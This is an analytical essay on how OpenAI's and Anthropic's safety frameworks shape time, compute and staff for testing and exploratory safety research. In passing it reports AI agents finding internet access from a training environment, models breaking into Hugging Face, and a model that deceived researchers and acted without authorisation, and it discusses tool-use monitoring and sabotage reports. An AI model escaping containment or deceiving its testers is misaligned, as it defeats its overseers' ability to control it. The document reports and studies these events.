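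OpenAI also used a lot of compute to have AI agents search its training environment for weaknesses. The agents found ways to get at least limited internet access through almost all the services that still had some connection to the internet, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models without internet access. It did not say how much compute the search took.

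On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The model had also tried to deceive researchers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The alignment testers found a problem and the company cancelled the launch because of it, which is what a required test is supposed to achieve. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

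### What released the resources?

The framework, the security incidents, outside pressure and the judgement of OpenAI's leaders could each explain some of this. The table compares the dates with what the framework required.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did | Does the framework explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Two models broke into Hugging Face | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or might reach the internet | Probably not; OpenAI had not said that either model was Critical |
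| Probably by 4 August | OpenAI was still dealing with the breach | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Not by itself |
| 7 August | Tests could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Slowed Astra's development and monitored all its use of tools | Yes, at least in part |
| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Stopped the run, then paused other work on its most capable models | No; the trigger was a failed security control |
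| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in alignment tests | Dropped the October launch | Apparently not; OpenAI cited its own standards, not a threshold |

The date of 4 August is an inference. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as finished but did not give its dates. If the pause lasted two full weeks, it began by 4 August, three days before the finding about Astra. There is other evidence that OpenAI was already slowing down. Earlier in the week of the finding, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

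The Critical clause therefore probably didn't start the pause in reinforcement learning. But "two weeks" may be a round number, and staff may have seen worrying results from Astra before OpenAI reached its formal conclusion. Constantin names both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for the pause. The finding could also have persuaded OpenAI to continue a pause it had begun for another reason.

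There is much stronger evidence that the framework led to the extra restrictions on Astra. OpenAI says it began monitoring all of Astra's tool use after determining that the model might be Critical, a level at which the framework requires safeguards during development. But the framework doesn't specify how much to spend on monitoring, and it left OpenAI to decide which Astra jobs were secure enough to continue.

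The July breach is the simplest explanation for the first stop, which came immediately afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its wider safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had shown how urgent the work was. The safeguards also cover dangers that the breach did not involve, so OpenAI may well have been planning some of them already, though a company naturally prefers to look as if it planned ahead.

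OpenAI was under outside pressure throughout. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. OpenAI is not known to have paused any training in response, and Fortune describes the August pause as the company's first over safety, so the request was apparently not enough by itself. By September the pressure had grown. Staff had resigned, former researchers' warnings had spread widely, and Sam Altman had talked to employees about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing might be a coincidence, but a launch that week would have been unusually awkward.

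Anthropic faced much of the same public pressure and did not pause in August. It said its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). General anxiety about AI therefore did not force every company to pause. The comparison doesn't show which of the other explanations matter, because Anthropic had not reported a breach like the one at Hugging Face, had in February dropped its general promise to pause, and had different leaders.

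In September, the judgement of OpenAI's leaders mattered most. The framework didn't require OpenAI to abandon a partly trained model or to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra after it had released GPT-6 Astra. But the leaders made these choices after two embarrassing incidents and under government scrutiny, so we can't infer what they would have done without that pressure. In April 2025, with no incident to explain and no model at a Critical threshold, they had accepted much shorter tests.

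The framework may also have had an effect through OpenAI's critics. On 25 July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the clause that requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model, and several experts asked why the company had not applied it to the models behind the breach. The pause in reinforcement learning was either already under way or began within about ten days. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the criticism influenced the decision, but the published clause allowed critics to say that OpenAI had promised to pause, rather than only that it should.

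### Who decides that a threshold is near?

When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the Critical definition, the company did not answer directly and said it was conducting a review. The definition is open to argument because it refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the breach might not have involved the most severe kind. He still thought that the models met the definition on a plain reading.

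A similar argument had come up in February over the High threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach High for cyberattacks, and experts said the company had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI answered that these were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. If the critics were right, a team could have gone without the resources to meet a written requirement. Either way, OpenAI decided what its own clause meant, and the team building the safeguards had nobody outside the company to appeal to.

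The published evidence therefore does not support the idea that a framework guarantees every required team a minimum of time and compute. At OpenAI, testing periods became shorter after the framework took effect. The requirement clearly secured extra resources once OpenAI itself said that Astra might be Critical. Before that, OpenAI did not invoke the clause despite evidence that outsiders found persuasive, though it did take other precautions after the breach.

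Even after a Critical finding, testers did not have a lot of time before release. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold and had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The release came at most 35 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. That was far longer than the few days some testers had in 2025, but far shorter than the six months for GPT-4. It is unclear how much the finding delayed the launch, since OpenAI had not announced a date. The testers also had more automated help than their predecessors, so 35 days may have been enough.

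The 20% monitoring overhead comes closest to a guaranteed minimum. It applies to any model at least as capable as Sol that uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, whether or not a launch is approaching. Sol was rated High, so this protection starts before a model reaches Critical. But OpenAI introduced the requirement in an announcement, and as of early December had not published a new framework that would make it a standing commitment.

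## Why does required work continue after its value falls?

A requirement can keep work going after it stops being useful, for reasons that have little to do with safety. If OpenAI wrote its monitoring rule into a new framework, managers would find it harder to cut the monitoring, or to replace it with a cheaper and better method if someone invented one.

The most obvious reason is that dropping a requirement looks like breaking a promise. When Anthropic dropped its general promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards, almost all mainstream coverage described the change as a retreat, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique from April 2026. Newspapers are much less likely to report that a company kept running a test that was no longer useful.

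Changing a requirement also takes work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires board approval for amendments and a public record of what changed, and California's law has its own rules on disclosing changes. Until October 2024, Anthropic's board had to approve individual tests in advance. The company dropped this requirement because its most accurate tests changed too often.

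An old test is easy to repeat because the software exists and staff know how to run it. Its past results are also useful for comparison. If testers change the questions every time, they can't tell whether a new model is more capable or the new questions are easier. They can solve this by running both tests on one or two models, but that adds work in the busy weeks before a release.

These reasons for continuing required work differ from the sunk cost fallacy, which is the mistake of continuing something only because you have already paid for it. Suppose a test cost $2 million to build, costs $50,000 to run on each new model, and now produces information worth only $20,000 per run. A manager who keeps the test to avoid wasting the $2 million is making a mistake, because that money is gone either way. But suppose dropping the test would take $300,000 of staff time for drafting, approval and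 public explanation. Dropping it would save $30,000 per model, so the company would have to release ten more models to recover the $300,000, and a sensible manager might keep the test.

These invented figures also suggest why changes come in batches. Once a company is rewriting its policy, fixing twenty things takes little more work than fixing one. Anthropic left the first version of its policy unchanged for almost 13 months, then changed the testing schedule, the thresholds and the safeguard rules all at once.

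### The year before version 3

In February 2025, Karnofsky began pressing for what became version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. He says that in the meantime the old requirements, including those behind the ASL-4 preparation, were distorting Anthropic's work on safeguards and risk assessment every day, and he wishes the change had come much faster. He also worries more generally that, under rigid requirements, staff who think a safeguard is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

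Drafting and persuading colleagues seem to have taken most of the year, so the board's vote probably doesn't explain the delay. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says staff had wide access to early discussions of something like version 3 in January 2025, and to similar drafts for at least three months before the release. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently".

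The delay may have done some good. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began pressing for the rewrite, and he counts the filters as a partial success of the old policy. If Anthropic had dropped its promise that February, the people finishing those safeguards would have lost one of their best arguments for getting help from other departments. They might have finished anyway, since Karnofsky wanted to replace the targets with better ones.

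Anthropic has changed the policy much more often since version 3. It made three revisions in the 29 months before that version and four in the 19 weeks after it. It has also revised the goals in its Roadmap quickly. In February 2026 it set a goal of launching ambitious security projects, and six weeks later replaced it with more detailed goals. By early May it had postponed one of the new deadlines.

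This counts against the idea that every published requirement is hard to change. But Anthropic replaced the February goal because it had already met that goal, and most of the four policy revisions clarified definitions or added oversight, which few people would call a betrayal. Only the change that removed the central promise was slow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic kept the Roadmap's goals out of the policy because they change so often. If he is right, Anthropic deliberately put the promises it expected to revise where it could easily revise them.

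Quick changes aren't always better, as the project on working under extreme security shows. In May, Anthropic said that after early discussions it doubted isolated networks, one part of the plan, were feasible within one or two years, but it still planned to finish the first phase. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. If staff had abandoned the project when it looked least promising, they might never have found out that part of it was practical.

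### Tests that models outgrew

Companies use many tests of dangerous abilities to show that a model is safely below a threshold. A model that fails an easy version of a task almost certainly can't do the hard version. Once models start passing, the test can no longer rule out the danger. But a pass doesn't prove the danger is real, because a model that does well on short tasks may still be unable to do a whole job. After that, the company learns little from running the test again.

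Anthropic had this problem with automated research. From March 2025, its policy had a separate threshold for a model that could, in a passage quoted by GovAI, "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.5, and later Opus 4.6, had reached this lower threshold. But it kept assessing models against the threshold because further duties under its policy depended on the result.

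The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was more useful because it directly examined whether the model might undermine the company's work, which matters even if nobody can agree whether the model matches a junior researcher. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after publishing the report, so the old judgement and its replacement overlapped only briefly.

In an earlier case, Anthropic treated an improvement to a test as a possible breach of its policy. The first version of the policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. By October 2024, staff had switched to tests that Anthropic considered stronger. Anthropic listed the switch among the ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy, because the text could be read as requiring an amendment first. Until Anthropic rewrote the policy to remove this ambiguity,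 cautious testers had a reason to keep using the weaker tasks.

The table gives the approximate lifespan of four requirements or goals that Anthropic dropped or replaced.

| Requirement or goal | In place | Problem Anthropic reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests every three months | September 2023 to October 2024 | Teams put frequent testing ahead of better testing | Longer intervals, with a separate trigger for large increases in effective computing power |
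| Stronger safeguards for models that can copy themselves and adapt without help | September 2023 to October 2024 | The abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 | A checkpoint that prompts further testing |
| Judging whether a model matches an entry-level researcher | March 2025 to February 2026 | The judgement was becoming too subjective | A higher threshold and regular Risk Reports |
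| Checking training data against Claude's published principles | February to October 2026 | The check found nothing that other reviews had missed | No routine check; other reviews continue |

The first three lasted roughly a year each, but they may have been useful for most of that time. Nobody has published the date when staff first thought otherwise. The data check, which was a Roadmap goal rather than a rule in the policy, ended soonest.

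Repeatedly replacing outdated thresholds makes them hard for outsiders to follow. Anthropic has used five versions of its thresholds for automated research since October 2024. In the latest, from July 2026, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other causes slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

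Mowshowitz wrote in August that he would expect the company to change a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. The July revision didn't have that result. Four months later, in the filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on expected models and its "overall rate of progress", so by then a test of any single model could not settle whether the threshold had been met.

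### Should promises be hard to drop?

Karnofsky complains that people came to treat the old RSP as a sacred cow. Mowshowitz thinks this attitude made the policy work, because a company has a reason to keep a promise if it expects people to be angry when it breaks it, and the RSP had no other strong means of enforcement. He also fears that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions now that it no longer has to stop if they aren't ready. If he is right, a requirement that is easy to drop gives a safety team little help when it argues for its budget.

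Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and that they benefited because critics left them alone. He still wants people to hold them accountable for breaking the promise. He also argues that a company can't experiment with firm commitments to see which ones work, because a commitment it is only trying out isn't firm.

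Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed changes. GovAI explains that the 2023 version also had an escape clause, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also covered a rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Thomas concedes that he and many other employees made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. GovAI thinks Anthropic failed to correct that impression, though it prefers an honest change to the policy over a promise the company would not have kept.

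The two sides disagree less about whether Anthropic should have kept the old policy than about whose judgement to trust when a requirement becomes burdensome. Mowshowitz says essentially nobody thinks the company should pause only because it once said it would. Karnofsky thinks well-informed staff can recognise when a rule has stopped helping and should be able to change it. His critics think a company's judgement is least reliable when a rule is burdensome, because the company then has so much to gain from deciding that the rule is pointless. Chris Painter of METR, who liked the new reports and roadmaps, worried that without fixed thresholds danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that raises the alarm.

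The timing of the rewrite partly supports both sides. Anthropic announced it before any model had forced the company to stop, and Mowshowitz credits the company for not waiting until the day it broke the promise. But by then Anthropic could barely rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold. Reaching it would have required the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that version 3 no longer commits the company to making that case, although the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. The security change of May 2025 fits the critics' view better, because it came eight days before the stricter rule would have applied.

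Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026 might meet that test, but by early December nobody could know how long it would last. It shows that Anthropic can pause without a binding promise, but not that it would do so against its leaders' wishes, which is what the critics wanted the promise to ensure.

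If staff would do the same thing whatever a required test found, the company could stop running it. But a test that has never found anything may still be useful, because it could still catch a later problem. Anthropic recently repeated its training data check on a new sample, and again it flagged nothing. Either there was nothing to find or the check couldn't find it. Staff could tell which by planting some bad examples in the data and seeing whether the check flags them, much as Anthropic already tests its alignment methods on deliberately misaligned models.

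Sample size also matters. If a perfect check examined 3,000 randomly chosen examples and found no problems, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000 (the upper 95% limit is about 3 divided by the sample size). At that rate, a million examples would contain about 1,000 problems.

It would also help to know where the people and computing power went after a requirement ended. If they went to better safety work, the requirement was probably keeping them from more useful work, but if they went to the next product, it was probably protecting the safety team's resources. Anthropic has not published where the resources used for the data check went.

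## Does required work displace exploratory research?

Required work displaces exploratory research if a company would have done more of that research without the requirement. A manager might take an alignment researcher off an open-ended project to help write a Risk Report. Tests and monitoring might use chips that the researcher needed. Ambitious researchers might also choose required work because their managers notice and reward it.

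A transfer would appear in a company's staffing records, and lost computing time would appear in its cluster logs. Career choices would be hard to detect even from inside the company, because nobody records the projects that researchers never proposed.

The staff and chips for required work don't have to come out of exploratory research. When Anthropic first tested Claude 3, capabilities teams did much of the work, so the testing probably mainly slowed progress on the models. The Superalignment researchers who told The New Yorker that they got 1–2% of OpenAI's compute blamed work that made money, not safety tests. If OpenAI's monitoring took even 5% of the company's compute, most of that would have to come from outside a team with a 1–2% share, though the team could still lose all its chips.

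### How rewards can pull researchers away

The standard account of how rewards distort effort comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test didn't measure. One teacher in South Carolina gave her geography class answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

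In the model, a worker has several tasks and decides how much effort to put into each. The employer can measure some of the results and pays more when those improve. Workers do some unmeasured work because they like it, as many teachers do. They put more effort into a task until the reward for a little more no longer outweighs the added burden. The outcome therefore depends on whether effort on one task makes effort on the other harder or easier.

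Suppose a researcher spends *r* hours a week on a risk report and *e* hours on exploratory research, and her fatigue for the week, in invented units, is ½*r*² + ½*e*² + *k* × *r* × *e*. An extra hour on the report then adds *r* + *ke* to her fatigue, and an extra hour of exploration adds *e* + *kr*. If *k* is positive, each task makes the other more tiring, and if it is negative, each makes the other easier. The company can reward her for the report but can't measure her exploration, so her only reward for exploring is her own interest, which stays the same.

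| | Reward for an extra hour on the report | Reward for an extra hour of exploration | Hours on the report | Hours of exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (*k* = ½), before | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks compete, after | 33 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Tasks help each other (*k* = −½), before | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks help each other, after | 13 | 10 | 24 | 22 |

The starting rewards differ between the two cases so that she begins with 20 hours of each task in both. The company then raises the reward for the report by 3, and she spends four more hours on it. She spends two fewer hours on exploration if the tasks compete, and two more if they help each other. If *k* were zero, she would still spend 20 hours on exploration.

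Work on a required report seems likely to compete with exploratory research if it means rerunning old tests and answering reviewers' comments. The two might help each other if the report requires a researcher to look for signs that a model is sabotaging its work, and she finds odd behaviour that she wants to understand.

The helpful case also depends on the researcher having spare time. Her week grows from 40 hours to 46, and if she couldn't work more than 40, every extra hour on the report would come out of exploration. The report might still give her better ideas for the exploration hours she had left. A company can add more hours than one researcher can because it can hire.

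Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how strongly an employer should reward the measured task. In the competing case, the researcher gives up half an hour of exploration for each extra hour on the report. If an hour of exploration is worth more than twice as much to the company as an hour on the report, a bigger reward for reports makes the company worse off. In an extreme version, where the worker can switch effort freely between the tasks and the unmeasured one is essential, the employer should pay a fixed wage even though it could measure and reward the other task.

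No AI company is known to pay researchers by the report, but Karnofsky expects missed Roadmap goals to affect performance reviews, which is roughly the kind of reward in the model. The model leaves out other rewards for exploratory research, such as the recognition across the field that a striking paper can bring and a section of a Risk Report rarely does. Many researchers also work on teams that do only one of the two kinds of work, so the rewards matter mainly when they choose which team to join.

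### What people inside the companies report

Karnofsky gives the most direct warning from inside a lab. He says that safety-minded employees often do much of the work created by policies like the RSP, which risks diverting them from what should be their top priorities. He was describing what could happen if a policy demanded a huge amount of work for a modest gain in safety. He didn't name any researcher who had been moved or any project that had stopped, so his remark is evidence that an informed insider considers the danger real, but not of how often it happens.

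The amount of required work can grow when a company releases models more often. In December 2024, critics noticed that the safety tests published with OpenAI's o1 model were for a different version from the one it released. An OpenAI engineer who posts as "roon" explained that progress was so fast that staff now had to write more model cards, according to *reminder ai safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a post on LessWrong. If each release needs a card, the team must grow, work faster or borrow people as releases become more frequent. The engineer didn't say that OpenAI had borrowed anyone from exploratory research. In this case, staff seem to have saved time on the tests instead.

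By July 2026, testing was putting more pressure on both staff and compute. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that several problems with testing were taking up safety and security researchers' time while companies raced to release models. Tests that can accurately measure hacking skills were becoming too expensive because bigger tests need ever more compute. However, some of the testers worked outside the companies, and it's unclear from the article what the researchers would otherwise have been doing. Security specialists, for example, might have worked on other hacking tests rather than exploratory research.

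Anthropic made the clearest admission of displacement in 2024, when it lengthened the interval between its evaluations partly because teams were prioritizing frequent testing over better testing. Developing a better test can be exploratory work, since nobody knows in advance whether a new method will succeed. A deadline every three months made that work harder for the people best placed to do it.

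### What the headcounts can show

A count of researchers by topic, repeated over several years, would be much better evidence than these remarks, but the public counts mostly don't provide this. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the leading companies. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, gives her total as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Her count doesn't separate alignment researchers from testers, so it couldn't show whether exploratory researchers had moved to required work.

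*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 604 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, including at non-profits. Because it lists them by organisation, it can't show moves between teams within a company.

Published research gives some idea of what the companies study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches and considers how much reason the companies had to pursue each one. It identifies three neglected areas: deliberately misaligned models built for study, risks from several AI systems interacting, and systems designed to be safe from the start, for example with formal proofs about their behaviour.

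Something other than frameworks must explain much of this neglect, because the papers date from January 2022 to July 2024 and none of the three companies had a framework for the first 20 of those 31 months. Anthropic now uses deliberately misaligned models to check its alignment methods, which suggests that required work can create a use for research that companies once neglected.

More recent data on publications is harder to interpret. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had an AI model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers published up to 2025. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, although both had frameworks. But commenters pointed out that Finke had left out many of Anthropic's alignment posts, which are on a separate site, and that companies don't publish most of their work on improving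 language models. The falling share might therefore just mean that Anthropic had started to write more about its products.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework but a D+ for existential safety, which covers technical safety research along with strategy and monitoring. OpenAI got a C+ and a D+, and Google DeepMind a C and a D. Displacement might produce a gap like this after a few years. But writing a decent framework is also much easier than working out how to control an AI system far more capable than people, so the grades would probably differ even if neither activity took resources from the other.

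### Studies of other organisations

Other industries have better data. *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), by Mary Benner and Michael Tushman, compared firms' patents in the photography and paint industries from 1980 to 1999 with the number of ISO 9000 certificates each firm held. Under ISO 9000, a set of quality standards that began in 1987, a firm documents its processes and follows them, and an outside body certifies that it does.

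Benner and Tushman measured exploration by how far each patent built on knowledge the firm had used in earlier patents. In both photography and paint, they found that firms with more process management produced more patents based on existing knowledge, and that these made up a larger share of their total. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, reports that in photography the number of patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm also fell significantly. The effect was weaker in paint.

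Photography firms also produced fewer patents that were only moderately exploratory. Patents that were at least 80% based on existing knowledge replaced patents that were less than 40% based on it. Something similar might happen at an AI lab if its researchers stopped adapting old tools to new problems and instead made small improvements to existing tests.

Benner continued this work in *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, which covers a decade of new products as photography moved from film to digital. Firms that used more process management responded less to the change. AI is closer to photography than to paint, because its technology is changing quickly and a company can suffer badly if it keeps perfecting an old method.

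Safety frameworks also differ from ISO 9000, which standardises how people work, often across a whole firm. A framework mainly requires certain outputs and leaves exploratory teams to work as they like. Anthropic's yearly procedural audit is similar to ISO certification, but the auditors check whether the company follows its policy, not how an interpretability researcher chooses experiments. Firms in the study may also have sought certificates because they had already decided to concentrate on their existing products, and a patent based on unfamiliar knowledge may be worthless.

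*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of scientists whose work is more like exploratory alignment research. One group was biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a research charity, and the other was similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its scientists a lot of freedom. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and deliverables that scientists define in advance.

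HHMI chooses exceptional scientists, so a simple comparison with NIH scientists would have overstated the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the HHMI group, and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI funding increased the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved into newer subjects and failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work.

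These results support the idea that early deadlines and fixed deliverables discourage exploration, though HHMI scientists also had more prestige and steadier money, which may account for part of the difference. The comparison with a lab is weakest on displacement, because NIH sets deliverables for the exploratory research itself, while a safety framework requires reports and tests that other people may handle. The study is therefore better evidence of what would happen if Anthropic made its exploratory researchers promise results every six months than of how a Risk Report affects researchers who never work on one.

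### How required work could help

A requirement can also increase a company's total spending on safety. Karnofsky says that as models have done better on tests of dangerous abilities, companies have acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards to match. Suppose, hypothetically, that a requirement makes a company hire 30 people but also takes up a tenth of its 50 exploratory researchers' time. The company loses the equivalent of five exploratory researchers. If the new staff spend a sixth of their time investigating surprises in the test results, they make up for that loss.

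The new staff might not do the same kind of research. They would investigate problems that their tests revealed, but nobody would be studying dangers that no test was designed to detect, which exploratory research is partly meant to find.

Required reports can at least show researchers which problems to study. Karnofsky says that writing the report on the ASL-3 safeguards left Anthropic much better able to understand its biggest weaknesses and made clear which parts of the argument mattered most. A researcher who learns that a safety argument depends on one untested assumption has a good research question, but she needs time to pursue it before the next report is due.

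A capability test has to find out what a model can do, but an alignment test has to find out what it will do when it has the chance to misbehave. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem". AISI has been developing new methods and tried some of them on three Anthropic models, including a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. Each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI lab in simulated scenarios. In this case, testing gave researchers access to a new model and a reason to invent methods for studying it.

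However, Anthropic gave this access as part of a continuing collaboration and might have done so without a framework. Other outside testers get much less access. Axios reports that they often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limits, which prevents large or thorough tests. A tester with three days and a usage cap will probably run tests they know will work.

AI agents may take over much of the routine testing. Staff freed by tools such as Anthropic's automated jailbreak finder could in principle spend the time on research. But automated tests use compute, so if a company runs 50 of them where it once ran five by hand, its researchers may have more time but fewer chips for their experiments. The company might also use the time saved to release models more often, and each release would need its own tests.

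### Displacement or uneven growth?

Suppose a company has 40 people on required work and 60 on exploratory research. Two years later it has 140 and 80. The exploratory share has fallen from 60% to 36%, but 20 more people are doing exploratory research. If the company would have employed 100 exploratory researchers without the requirement, the requirement displaced 20. If it would have employed only 70, perhaps because required work helped persuade its leaders that safety mattered, the requirement added 10.

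Nobody can observe the company without the requirement, but its records could make one explanation much more likely than the other.

| Evidence | If required work displaces research | If growth is merely uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exploratory researchers | It falls, or grows more slowly once a requirement begins | It keeps growing at its earlier rate while required teams grow faster |
| Source of staff for required work | Exploratory teams, which don't get replacements | New hires, contractors or capabilities teams |
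| Exploratory teams' requests for compute | Managers refuse more of them when tests are due | Managers approve them about as often as before |
| Projects interrupted by a deadline | Researchers abandon them or return much later | Researchers resume them and make up the lost time |

Anthropic halved the number of scheduled testing rounds in October 2024, which offers a good way to test whether required work displaces exploratory research. If testing had been taking time from exploratory research, researchers should have had more time for their own projects over the following year. Anthropic could check this against its staffing and compute records, but it would have to allow for the company's rapid growth and for testers who used the extra months to improve their tests, as intended.

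Headcounts would still miss researchers who kept their jobs but changed what they study. An interpretability researcher might spend the year improving a tool that will appear in the next Risk Report instead of asking whether the tool is based on a mistaken assumption. The company would still count her as an exploratory researcher and could truthfully say it had reassigned nobody. To find this displacement, someone would have to read project proposals from before and after the requirement took effect and compare how many in each group had no obvious use in a report.

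## How could a framework protect exploratory research?

In its framework, a company could promise to start certain kinds of project, to produce evidence that only new research can supply, to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety, or to publish how it uses its chips. AI companies have already tried some version of each. A company can't promise the result of exploratory research, because nobody knows it yet.

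### Naming research projects as goals

Anthropic took this approach with its security moonshots. In February 2026, it set a goal of starting one to three projects by 1 April and listed seven candidates. One was a small mock-up of a research lab under extreme security, to show how much the precautions slowed people down. Another was a pilot in which even Anthropic's own researchers would use models only through an interface, without direct access to the weights. Each project was supposed to produce working answers to its main questions within six months.

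Anthropic had begun two projects by 2 April. The mock-up came from the list, but the other, provable inference, did not. It was meant to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights, so that staff would notice if an intruder had altered the model. Anthropic had promised only to begin some projects of a certain kind, so its staff still had the freedom, which exploratory researchers need, to choose one that wasn't on the list.

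| Project | Goal for 30 September 2026 | Position on 19 October 2026 | Resources stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock secure research environment | List the components needed and estimate costs and timelines | Prototypes built to measure lost productivity; an inventory of controls, some going into use; little work on physical security | None |
| Provable inference, now "inference verification" | Build a prototype | A prototype checks live outputs against specific weights; Anthropic signs all its internal model traffic | None |

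Both projects produced something useful. The signing system has detected one very rare, harmless fault. Staff working on the mock-up went beyond the list and estimates they had promised for September, although they set physical security aside to do other work. Anthropic then removed the moonshot goal from its Roadmap without setting a new one. It still expects to have completed significant moonshots by the time its models can automate research, and it names these two projects, but it has published no further dates for them.

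All seven candidate projects, including the two chosen, were about security. Anthropic could set a similar goal for alignment, such as starting two projects on how to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. The six-month deadline might not suit this research, though. The engineers could build a prototype in that time, but a researcher who had to answer her main question by September would probably choose an easier question. Azoulay and colleagues' comparison of biologists' grants suggests the same thing.

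A company could easily meet this kind of goal while doing little research. One employee can "begin" a project in an afternoon, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met its goals. Anthropic could strengthen the promise by stating the resources it will commit, for example four researchers for a year with a set amount of computing power. An auditor could check whether it had provided them, even if the project failed. Anthropic would then have had to say how many resources it moved from the mock-up to ordinary security work in May.

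### Requiring evidence that needs new research

In 2023, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that requiring developers to show a real understanding of their models would move resources to interpretability. If a company can't train its next model until it can explain what the current one is doing, everyone who wants the next model has a reason to fund that research. The company wouldn't have to specify a method, so the researchers could try whatever seemed promising.

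The effect depends on what other evidence the company can use. To argue that a model won't sabotage its work, a company could show that the model can't do so unnoticed, that monitoring would catch it, or that the model has no tendency to try. Testers can often support the first argument with existing methods, and engineers can build the monitors. The third argument is the most likely to need the understanding Hubinger had in mind. In the current RSP, Anthropic recommends some combination of this evidence and accepts that an early case may "rely heavily on capability limitations". A company can therefore put off the difficult research while its models are weak, but it may then have only months to do years of research once the capability argument fails.

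Anthropic's strictest standard of this kind applies to models that can automate research. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that such models have not acquired dangerous goals, while considering that the models may have manipulated the evidence. Making that argument would probably take new science. But the standard is on the industry-wide list introduced in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), so Anthropic hasn't committed to meeting it on its own.

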